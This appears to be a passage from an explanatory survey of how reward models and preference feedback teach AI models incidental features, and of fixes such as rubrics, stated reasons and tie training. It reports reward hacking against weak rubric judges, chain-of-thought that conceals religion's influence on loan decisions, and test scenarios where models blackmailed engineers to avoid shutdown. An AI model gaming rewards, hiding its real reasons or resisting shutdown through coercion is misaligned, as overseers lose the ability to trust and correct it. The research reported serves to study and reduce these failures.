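The figures by group complicate this conclusion. When the labels were hidden, the balance of favourable over unfavourable changes fell by 3.7 points for women and 3.2 for men, and by 3.3 for Black people, 2.9 for white people and 5.0 for Hispanic people. Apart from the larger fall for Hispanic people, the models became harsher towards every group by similar amounts. Labels may well prompt a model to be considerate towards the people they describe, but these averages show little sign of hidden prejudice against particular groups.

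The main weakness of the design is that the puzzle also gives the model extra work. A control puzzle without identities showed that this extra work explained most of the gap in the smaller open models. In the most advanced models, whether the label was visible mattered more. GPT-4o and two others moved in the opposite direction and treated people better without labels. In a version that used first names instead of puzzles to convey identity, most models still shifted the same way as they had with the puzzles.

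### Reasons that models leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning shows which features the models used. Whenever editing a feature changed a decision, another model judged whether that feature was cited as a reason in the reasoning from either before or after the edit. They called a feature's influence unverbalized if the feature had a significant effect but was cited in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

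Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence described them as belonging to a minority religion rather than the majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it rejected an applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, then approved an applicant who was identical except for religion, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

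Other researchers also found a loose connection between reasoning and decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found a correlation below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that models mention subtle influences much less often than explicit ones, though auditors are more likely to need help with the subtle ones.

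To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain features and either disclose or hide that preference. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 disclosed ones. It missed the other six because the checking model misclassified ordinary financial terms as mentions of the feature.

The method's weak point is how it decides what counts as a stated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast mentions race and gender far more than the other models do. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it often mentioned such a feature only to call it irrelevant. The method counts this as stating the feature, so it drops the feature from the list of hidden influences even if the feature did affect the decision. Grok's short list is therefore stronger evidence that it mentions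 these features often than that its decisions are fair.

### What a reward model pays for

Developers can look for unwanted weights before reinforcement learning begins, by testing the reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this with a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs, which Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless, and with an open reward model trained on it. They had GPT-4 label the responses for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were what they call spoiler features, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted this regression to the reward model's scores:

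$$r(t) = \alpha_p + \sum_j \beta_j\,t_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the score of response *t*, and *t* with the subscript *j* is 1 if the response has feature *j* and 0 if not. α adjusts for the prompt, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The coefficient β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

Harmlessness added 2.09 points, whereas it had subtracted 0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model not yet trained on this dataset. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.81 means an eloquent response should beat an otherwise equal one 69% of the time.

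A regression shows only which features go with high scores, so Revel and colleagues also rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while trying to keep the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a response sounded clearly mattered. For example, making a rejected response more positive raised the odds of a new disagreement with the human labels by about 12%.

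The original 26% disagreement is harder to interpret because some of the human labels may be wrong. In the pairs that the reward model misjudged both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 34% of the time.

The regression's results depend on which features are listed and how they are labeled. If nobody labels urgency, formality's coefficient will include some of urgency's effect. Revel and colleagues also found that different language models sometimes gave different labels. The method works less well when features almost always occur together, which is when a reward model is most likely to confuse them. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. If half of all requests were urgent and half were formal, this rule would remove formality once the two features were both present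 or both absent in about 95% of requests.

### Features that nobody named

Minimal pairs, factorial designs, broken pairings and SEAL's regression all require someone to name a feature before testing for it. Reading a model's reasoning can suggest features to test, but only those the model mentions.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of which features to test. A language model reads 30 cases, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and proposes features that might matter. Using this method, they found that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers when hiring for a software job, a preference that an earlier audit of the same résumés had not covered. But the method can't test a feature that the language model doesn't propose. In five repeated runs on loan applications, it found a gender preference every time and a preference for proficient English in four. It did not flag formal tone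 in GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, but it is unclear from their results whether tone had no effect or the language model never proposed it.

Another approach is to start with the training data. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles that would explain its labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the features before asking a language model for any names. Their method has three steps:

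1. A program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other within each pair. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes complicated data as a sum of a few recurring patterns, then learns 32 patterns from these differences. A typical pair needs only about four of them.
2. A language model looks at pairs in which a pattern is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example that one uses emojis. Another model applies this description to new pairs, and the researchers discard it if it doesn't match the pattern.
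3. A regression estimates how much each pattern changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because voters preferred an answer that contained harmful material. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, a reward model trained on the data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Informal language raised the chance of winning by 7 percentage points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 in a dataset called PRISM, so combining the two datasets would give a model conflicting training on formality.

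One finding closely resembles the relief example. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

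The method detects what goes with approval, which may differ from what caused it. It estimates the effect of each pattern separately, so in the relief archive it would show that formal requests win 90% of the time, even though the approver never considered formality. That result is useful as a warning about what a model could learn, but it would be wrong as a description of the approver. Averages can also hide disagreement. Annotators in Community Alignment generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

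This kind of audit misses some signals because they are too faint. Predicting the labels from the named patterns gave about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so the patterns leave out a good deal of what predicts the labels. By testing the trained model, Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 tends to give in to objections, which comparing the two responses in each pair would not have revealed.

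### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also search for unnamed features in a reward model's internal activity. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes such a search in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on the same Anthropic data that Revel and colleagues used. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity at each of six layers into 32,000 features. They estimated how much each feature affected the reward, then removed the most promising ones one at a time and measured the change.

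Some of the features had little to do with quality. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling users that they were right and the model was wrong. Web addresses lowered the score. A reader of the post then counted the pairs in the training data where only one response contained a secure web address, and found that this response was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199. As in the relief archive, the data contained many exceptions, but the reward model still penalized web addresses.

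Removing the features seldom cancelled the whole change in score, so they did not fully explain it. The researchers also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward. Another reader asked whether the method worked better than simply reading high-scoring answers, noticing that many include "thank you", and testing the idea with an edit. The post does not make that comparison.

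*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related method for examining a language model after training. Small predictors, called probes, estimate from the model's internal activity what feedback its output would have received. Comparing these estimates with the true feedback shows how accurately the model has learned what its trainers rewarded.

Finding an internal feature is easier than working out what it responds to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines this second problem in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had often labelled a component as moral because it reacted differently to moral and neutral prompts. But a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and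 contains the word "morally", so a component could be reacting to any of these.

Liga and colleagues wrote three kinds of minimal pairs of short phrases. Moral pairs contrast good and bad conduct, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The second kind applies another standard, such as manners, to conduct like greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The third kind, such as a good or bad harvest, doesn't involve anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally".

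The researchers first examined attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase but copied in one head's output from the better version, then measured how far the model's verdict moved. They had already identified ten heads in each model that affected moral verdicts, and these heads contributed about as much to judgments about manners, prudence, craftsmanship and evidence. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads weakened both kinds of judgment.

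The features from sparse autoencoders tracked moral content even less than they had seemed to, and mostly detected the word "morally". When a prompt ended in that word, they responded to phrases about topics such as harvests 70% to 99% as strongly as to moral phrases. Without it, their response to moral phrases dropped to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. The original search had compared moral prompts that ended in "morally" with neutral prompts that didn't, so it confused content with wording, just as a model trained on the relief archive confuses urgency with formality.

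The models may still have moral concepts. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models picked the same standard as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. The autoencoders captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed the relevant information. The study also covers only short phrases and fairly small models. For an auditor, the name of an internal feature is a guess until someone tests it on new cases that separate the things that occurred together when the feature was found.

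## Feedback that says what earned the approval

An audit can reveal a weight on formality only after training has created it. Developers can also change the feedback to include some of the information a holistic verdict leaves out. Approvers can score parts of a decision separately or give a reason for each verdict, and developers can explain the reasons to the model before training it on decisions.

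### Separate scores for separate faults

Wu and colleagues, whose workers marked faulty stretches of text, used the marks to train separate reward models for a question-answering task. One looked for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in each part of a sentence, and another for false or unverifiable claims in each sentence. A third scored the whole answer for completeness. The reward at token *t* was

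$$r_t = \sum_k w_k R_k(t) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P(y_t)}{P_0(y_t)}$$

Here *R*ₖ is the score from reward model *k* if token *t* ends a stretch of text that model scores, and zero otherwise. The developers choose the weights *w*. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, *P*₀.

In one example, a user asks whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, and the second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for accuracy. A single reward of −0.35 for the whole answer would have discouraged the true sentence along with the false one.

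Overall preferences were also harder to predict. A reward model trained on them matched the workers' choices on new pairs only 57% of the time, while the completeness model picked the more complete answer 71% of the time. Workers took about six minutes per question whether they marked up one answer in detail or compared four overall.

Wu and colleagues then had workers compare the resulting models on 200 questions. The model trained on separate scores gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant text. Workers preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, but this gain is less certain, because a gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

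Someone also has to choose the weights. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but less accurate and less complete. Without the relevance score, the model copied long passages from its sources. Fixed weights are the same for every case, whereas an approver who compares whole answers can decide each time how much each fault matters.

Process supervision applies the same idea to reasoning by scoring each step of a solution, with or without scoring the final answer. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to math problems. Given many attempts at each problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers alone.

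Steps in moral reasoning are harder to score because people disagree about which ones are valid. Scoring them also assumes that the written steps produced the decision. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations for its loan decisions left out the influence of religion, yet a grader would probably have passed them.

### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, many developers have split verdicts with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a good answer to consult. Another model, the judge, then checked the trained model's answers against them. The simplest way to combine the results is a weighted sum:

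$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *s* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10.

The second version did better overall. The table gives its results on HealthBench, a test that scores answers in medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians.

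| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric added about eight points without a reference answer and about four with one. So part of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also does. HealthBench may also overstate the benefit of rubric training, because it too grades answers against checklists. On multiple-choice science questions, rubrics improved on an overall score by at most 7% in relative terms. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, worked less well than criteria written for each question.

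A rubric narrows what the score depends on, but the model still receives only one number per answer. If answers that meet the criteria also tend to open with an apology, GRPO still reinforces the apology. Wu and colleagues avoid some of this by scoring particular stretches of text.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much of it to compressing complex aims into one number. If so, rubrics should help, but a model can also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without fulfilling its intent.

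A model can win approval by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting, and measured the share of these credits that three more advanced models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of all the false credits went to answers that met only some of a criterion's several requirements, and another fifth went to answers that merely mentioned the right topic.

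They also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure closely followed the advanced judges' scores during training and stopped improving at about the time the real gains ended.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the three advanced models used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point after training, but conciseness fell by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9.

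Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this because 90% of their weight was on things an answer should include, and only 9% was on things it should avoid or on checking that its claims were true. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

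A moral rubric could easily have the same imbalance. Criteria such as "acknowledges the relative's feelings" and "mentions consent" are easy to write and check, but a model could meet all of them and still give bad advice.

Two proposed defences change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one template. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. With either defence, developers still have to decide how to combine the criteria.

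### When the parts don't add up

Suppose the relief organisation scores its assistant with a rubric. Answering the more urgent request first is worth 3 points. Explaining the choice, giving the other person a waiting time, offering a phone number and thanking both people are worth 1 point each. An assistant that answers the wrong request first but does everything else gets 4 points out of 7, while one that answers the right request first and does nothing else gets 3.

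This is Kagan's additive fallacy in the form of a reward, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows its effects in medical advice. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria. This raised coverage, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, from 26.6 to 32.1. But it lowered appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral was clear, from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

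Length alone didn't explain the drop, because shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same. Changing the criteria's weights didn't prevent the drop. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and measured how many points the reward changed. They compared the weighted sum with two alternatives that group the criteria and count a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

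| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommends a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Leaves out the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about a point, so the weighted sum barely penalised leaving out the key recommendation but gave a large reward for adding a name. A failure clause cancels a whole group if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care.

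Grouping works because an answer can expect to gain little from meeting an easy criterion if it is unlikely to meet the hard ones in the same group. If the criteria are met independently, the expected gain from meeting one more is the group's weight times the chance of meeting all the others. In a group of three where the model meets each of the other two half the time, that gain is a quarter of the group's weight.

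Training with failure clauses raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both much higher than with the weighted sum. Appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping also loses some of the information that made rubrics attractive, because each group is judged as a whole and the reward doesn't show which criterion made it fail.

Giving one overall judgement on the full list of original criteria recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the criteria without rewording them. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge weighed the criteria as a whole. Both results suggest that a written list helps a judge notice what matters, but that adding up scores by a fixed formula is a poor way to reach a verdict. This may depend on the task, because in writing and general dialogue, judges who didn't see a rubric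 preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one.

When a reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some judges give each criterion a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes how meeting one criterion can then raise the reward more than meeting another of equal weight, even if the judge is right about both.

Researchers have begun to train moral reasoning with rubrics too. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) bases its reward on MoReBench, a set of moral scenarios with criteria written by people. A small judge, trained to imitate GPT-5's rulings, agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on general scenarios and 69% on those about particular ethical theories. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, agreed with stronger models 76% to 83% of the time. The measures may differ, but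 69% looks low enough for a model to learn to exploit the judge's errors. The rubrics are also open to question, because *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses MoReBench and concludes that models' poor results came partly from the wording and coverage of the criteria.

### Moral rules written as formulas

If a moral rule is simple enough, developers can calculate the reward without an approver. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with a small Gemma model that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

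One version of the model, which followed a duty-based (deontological) ethic, lost 3 points of reward whenever it defected against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. A utilitarian version received the two players' combined points as its reward. Both versions learned to follow their rule in the training game. The duty-based version also almost never broke its rule in four other games with different payoffs and new names for the actions.

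The utilitarian version did less well in the other games. In one of them, the model kept cooperating even though players get 4 points each if they both choose the action labelled as defecting, and only 1 each if they both cooperate. In the training game, cooperating always added 2 points to the combined total, from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector, so a model that simply cooperated in every round would also maximise the total. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model became biased towards cooperation for this reason, or that it couldn't take the other player's last move into account.

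Another test showed that the models had also attached value to the names of the actions. In training, "action1" meant cooperating and "action2" meant defecting. When the researchers swapped the meanings, the model trained to be selfish kept choosing action2 and so appeared highly moral, while the models trained on moral rewards appeared worse.

An explicit formula removes any doubt about what the approver wanted, but as in CoinRun, the model can still learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. Formulas are also hard to extend beyond games. The utilitarian reward requires a number for how well each person fares, which is rarely available for real decisions. A duty such as not betraying a cooperator requires less information, but someone still has to define betrayal.

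### A reason as a direction

Instead of dividing the verdict, an approver can add a reason to it. Hwang and colleagues, whose example of the large red box showed how size and colour can be confused, developed a method called ReCouPLe for using such reasons. It has four steps:

1. A network turns a recording of what the robot did into a list of numbers, φ. A language model, which training doesn't change, turns the description of the task into a list of the same length, θ. The reward is the product φ·θ.
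2. The same language model turns the approver's reason, such as "the cube is larger", into another list, ψ. This list defines a direction in the space that φ occupies.
3. The method splits φ into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

4. Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way. Training adjusts the network so that the reason's share predicts which recording the approver preferred, while the remainder is the same for both recordings. Another term in the loss limits the reason's share, so that it doesn't absorb the whole reward.

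In the relief example, suppose φ is (urgency, formality), θ gives both equal weight, and the reason is "more urgent". If the preferred request scores one unit higher on each feature, the reason's share of the reward differs by 1 between the two requests, and so does the remainder. The penalty is the square of the difference in the remainder. Training reduces this penalty by changing the network until formality no longer affects the reward.

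Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. Then they swapped the colours. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly after the swap. Every model had scored at least 94% before the swap.

| Training method | Picking | Placing |
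|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, separate model for each task | 54 | 83 |
| Comparisons only, one model for both tasks | 60 | 82 |
| Reasons as an additional prediction target | 62 | 80 |
| ReCouPLe | 82 | 94 |

The third method also used the reasons, but did nothing to stop other features from affecting the reward. Its poor results suggest that the penalty on the remainder matters, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed that penalty from ReCouPLe. With four tasks, ReCouPLe did best or tied for best on three, but it scored 86% on the pulling task, while both of the simpler methods that trained one model on all the tasks scored 91%.

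Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the phrase "the cube is larger" will lead the network to size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could place colour along the reason's direction and still predict every label. But the two tasks shared a reason and had opposite colours, and size is the simplest feature that fits both. The reasons therefore helped the network use a contrast that was already in the data. A language model might need less help, because its training data includes a lot of text about what makes a situation urgent, but Hwang and colleagues tested only simulated robots.

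Requiring the remainder to be equal can also be too strict. An approver who says "more urgent" may also have cared about consent, and the strict version would treat consent as incidental, like formality. A looser version requires only that the reason's share differ more than the remainder does. In a test with several different reasons and a misleading background colour, the looser version ranked 79% and 90% of pairs correctly on two tasks, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version and 23% and 11% for ordinary comparisons.

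Reasons take time to write, but not every pair needs one. ReCouPLe scored 78% on the picking task even when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Varying the wording of the reasons raised its score from 82% to 87%.

### Reasons that aren't the real ones

A program supplied all of those reasons, and each named something that the true reward depended on, though not always what decided that particular label. People's reasons are less reliable. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of their participants' answers about moral principles without telling them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

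An inaccurate reason isn't always harmful. Suppose an approver faces two requests that are almost equally urgent, picks the formal one because it reads better, and believes they picked it because it was slightly more urgent. Training on the stated reason would shift credit from formality to urgency, as the approver would want on reflection. But if the formal request is the less urgent one, the stated reason is harmful. The model then learns from the example that formal requests are urgent, and a reward model that relies on the word "urgent" may learn this more firmly than it would from the verdict alone.

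Stated reasons work best as evidence of what approvers endorse, and developers could check them against the facts of the case. If an approver cites urgency, a second person can check whether the chosen request was more urgent. This would take more work than collecting the reason alone, but it would catch the damaging cases, where the stated reason doesn't match the facts.

### Right verdicts from judges with wrong reasons

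Many AI judges now write a critique of two responses before choosing one, and developers train them by rewarding the right choice. This creates a related problem, because with only two options, a judge can often be right by luck or for a bad reason.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first answer but says that both are accurate and that the first has better structure. The human reviewer prefers the first because the second contains historical errors. Rewarding the judge's choice would reinforce its attention to structure, which is an incidental feature here.

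The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Correct choices with flawed critiques were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

Their remedy gives the judge a reward of 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and a bonus if the main points of its critique also match a human reviewer's. Another language model compares the two critiques. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified sound critiques 92% of the time when it could compare them with a human critique, and 73% of the time without one. Two small judges trained with the bonus chose the better response more often than judges trained on choices alone.

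Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also used a limited set of them to train a model that predicts the bonus, and kept updating that model as the judge changed. This did about as well as having a human critique for every pair. The approach still depends on reviewers giving good reasons. If they praise structure and overlook errors, the judge learns from the bonus to do the same.

### Paying for moral vocabulary

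In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) reward a model for both its moral decision and the reasoning it writes. They had Claude Sonnet 4 decide 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, using utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics for each one. For each theory, they then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on 119 dilemmas where the theories conflict.

The copy received 3 points for choosing the theory's preferred action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also received 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. With this cap, a wrong decision could earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right decision with no listed words.

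The cap doesn't stop the model from learning to use the words for their own sake. An and Du used GRPO with four answers to each dilemma. If all four make the same decision, they differ only in vocabulary, and the whole update trains the model to use more of the listed words, an incidental feature that the developers chose to reward.

On 50 other dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's alignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological copy's from 0.21 to 0.66. Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.59. These scores compare the three theories with one another and are not percentages of correct decisions. An and Du selected each copy from the point in training when it scored highest on those same 50 dilemmas, which biases the results upward. The deontological copy's score fell after its peak.

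It is also unclear what the utilitarian copy learned. Each dilemma offers two actions, and the second was the utilitarian choice in 41% of cases but the deontological choice in only 25%, so when the two theories conflict, the utilitarian answer tends to be the second one. In the examples An and Du give, it is also the more drastic one, such as killing a wounded enemy who will soon fight again. A copy that had learned to pick the second option, or the drastic one, could score well without weighing any outcomes. Swapping the order of the options would test whether the copy relies on position, and dilemmas in which restraint produces the better outcome would test whether it favors drastic actions. Training another copy without the word list would show whether rewarding the reasoning had any effect.

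### Explaining the reasons to the model

Developers can also train the model on text that explains the reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants its models to have, mostly explains its aims instead of listing rules. One reason is that a model might draw broad conclusions about itself from a narrow rule. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. Besides the rule, the model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. That trait could then affect many conversations that aren't emotional.

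Each approved referral could reflect either concern for the user or self-protection, but self-protection better explains the ones that don't help the user. Explaining why a referral was approved is supposed to favour the intended reading, concern for the user. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few for especially dangerous requests. Its constitution presents the argument about traits as the company's current understanding, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

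In one experiment, Anthropic added a stage called model spec midtraining between pretraining and the usual training on examples of good behaviour. In this stage, a model trains on invented documents that discuss the contents of its specification and the reasons behind them. The researchers reason that examples alone don't show which principle they illustrate. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models that went through this stage followed their intended values significantly better, including in situations the training had not covered.

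*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more dramatic failure from earlier tests, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to such situations lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the same responses also included the ethical deliberation behind them.

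A different dataset, in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well as training data that imitated the test scenarios, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. This is better evidence that the model learned something general. The advice was about other people's choices and the test was about the model's own, so the dataset would have taught the model little about the test's surface features.

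The drop from 15% to 3% has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned the reasons themselves, or it may have learned to deliberate before acting, which can help regardless of which reasons it learned. Lee and colleagues roughly halved omission bias by having models reason first, with no further training. Training another copy on equally long deliberation with poor arguments would help separate the two explanations.

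## Training that breaks the link between relevant and incidental features

Rubrics and stated reasons mean more work for the approver. Developers can also keep holistic verdicts and change the cases that the approver judges. In the relief archive, a model that misreads urgency relies on formality because the two occur together in 90% of pairs. Developers can lower that figure by adding pairs in which formality doesn't help predict the verdict, or they can alter the reward model so that formality has less effect on its scores.

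### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose tie training. A *tie* is a pair of responses to the same prompt that are equally good. Developers collect some ties, randomly label one response in each as preferred, and mix them with the ordinary pairs. Alternatively, they can include every tie twice, with a different response labeled as preferred each time. The loss function stays the same.

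A random label looks like pure noise, but a model can learn from it. Suppose two requests are equally urgent and the model scores the formal one a point higher, which by the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. If the coin favours the formal request, training raises the weight on formality with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other request. If the coin favours the informal request, training lowers the weight with a strength of 0.73. The downward push is larger, so the weight shrinks over many ties. The average loss for a tie is

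$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right]$$

where *m* is the gap between the two scores. This loss is smallest when *m* is zero, so the pushing stops once the model is indifferent. The tie has no direct effect on the weight for urgency, because the two requests don't differ in urgency.

The same applies to any other feature that differs between the two requests, such as a letterhead. Developers can therefore collect ties that vary in many ways without knowing which features are incidental, as long as they know that the two responses in each tie are equally good. The labels must also be balanced, because if annotators broke each tie by instinct and usually picked the formal request, the ties would strengthen the habit they were meant to remove.

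Moya and colleagues proved that ties reduce the incidental weights, using the same straight-line approximation as before and a further technical condition. If the incidental features vary equally and independently of one another, the size of their combined weight changes by at most this factor:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in an incidental feature within ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same average within ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and λ equals σ², the factor is 0.75. If σ² is instead five times λ, the factor is 0.375, so ties reduce it more when their incidental features differ more.

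### What ties do to the relief assistant

The table continues the relief example, with an error variance of 0.36 in the model's reading of urgency. "Exceptions" are pairs in which the more urgent request is the informal one. The last column assumes the errors follow a bell curve.

| Training data | Urgency | Formality | Exceptions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 63% |
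| A quarter ties, between different requests | 0.52 | 0.29 | 77% |
| A quarter ties, each one request worded two ways | 0.59 | 0.25 | 84% |
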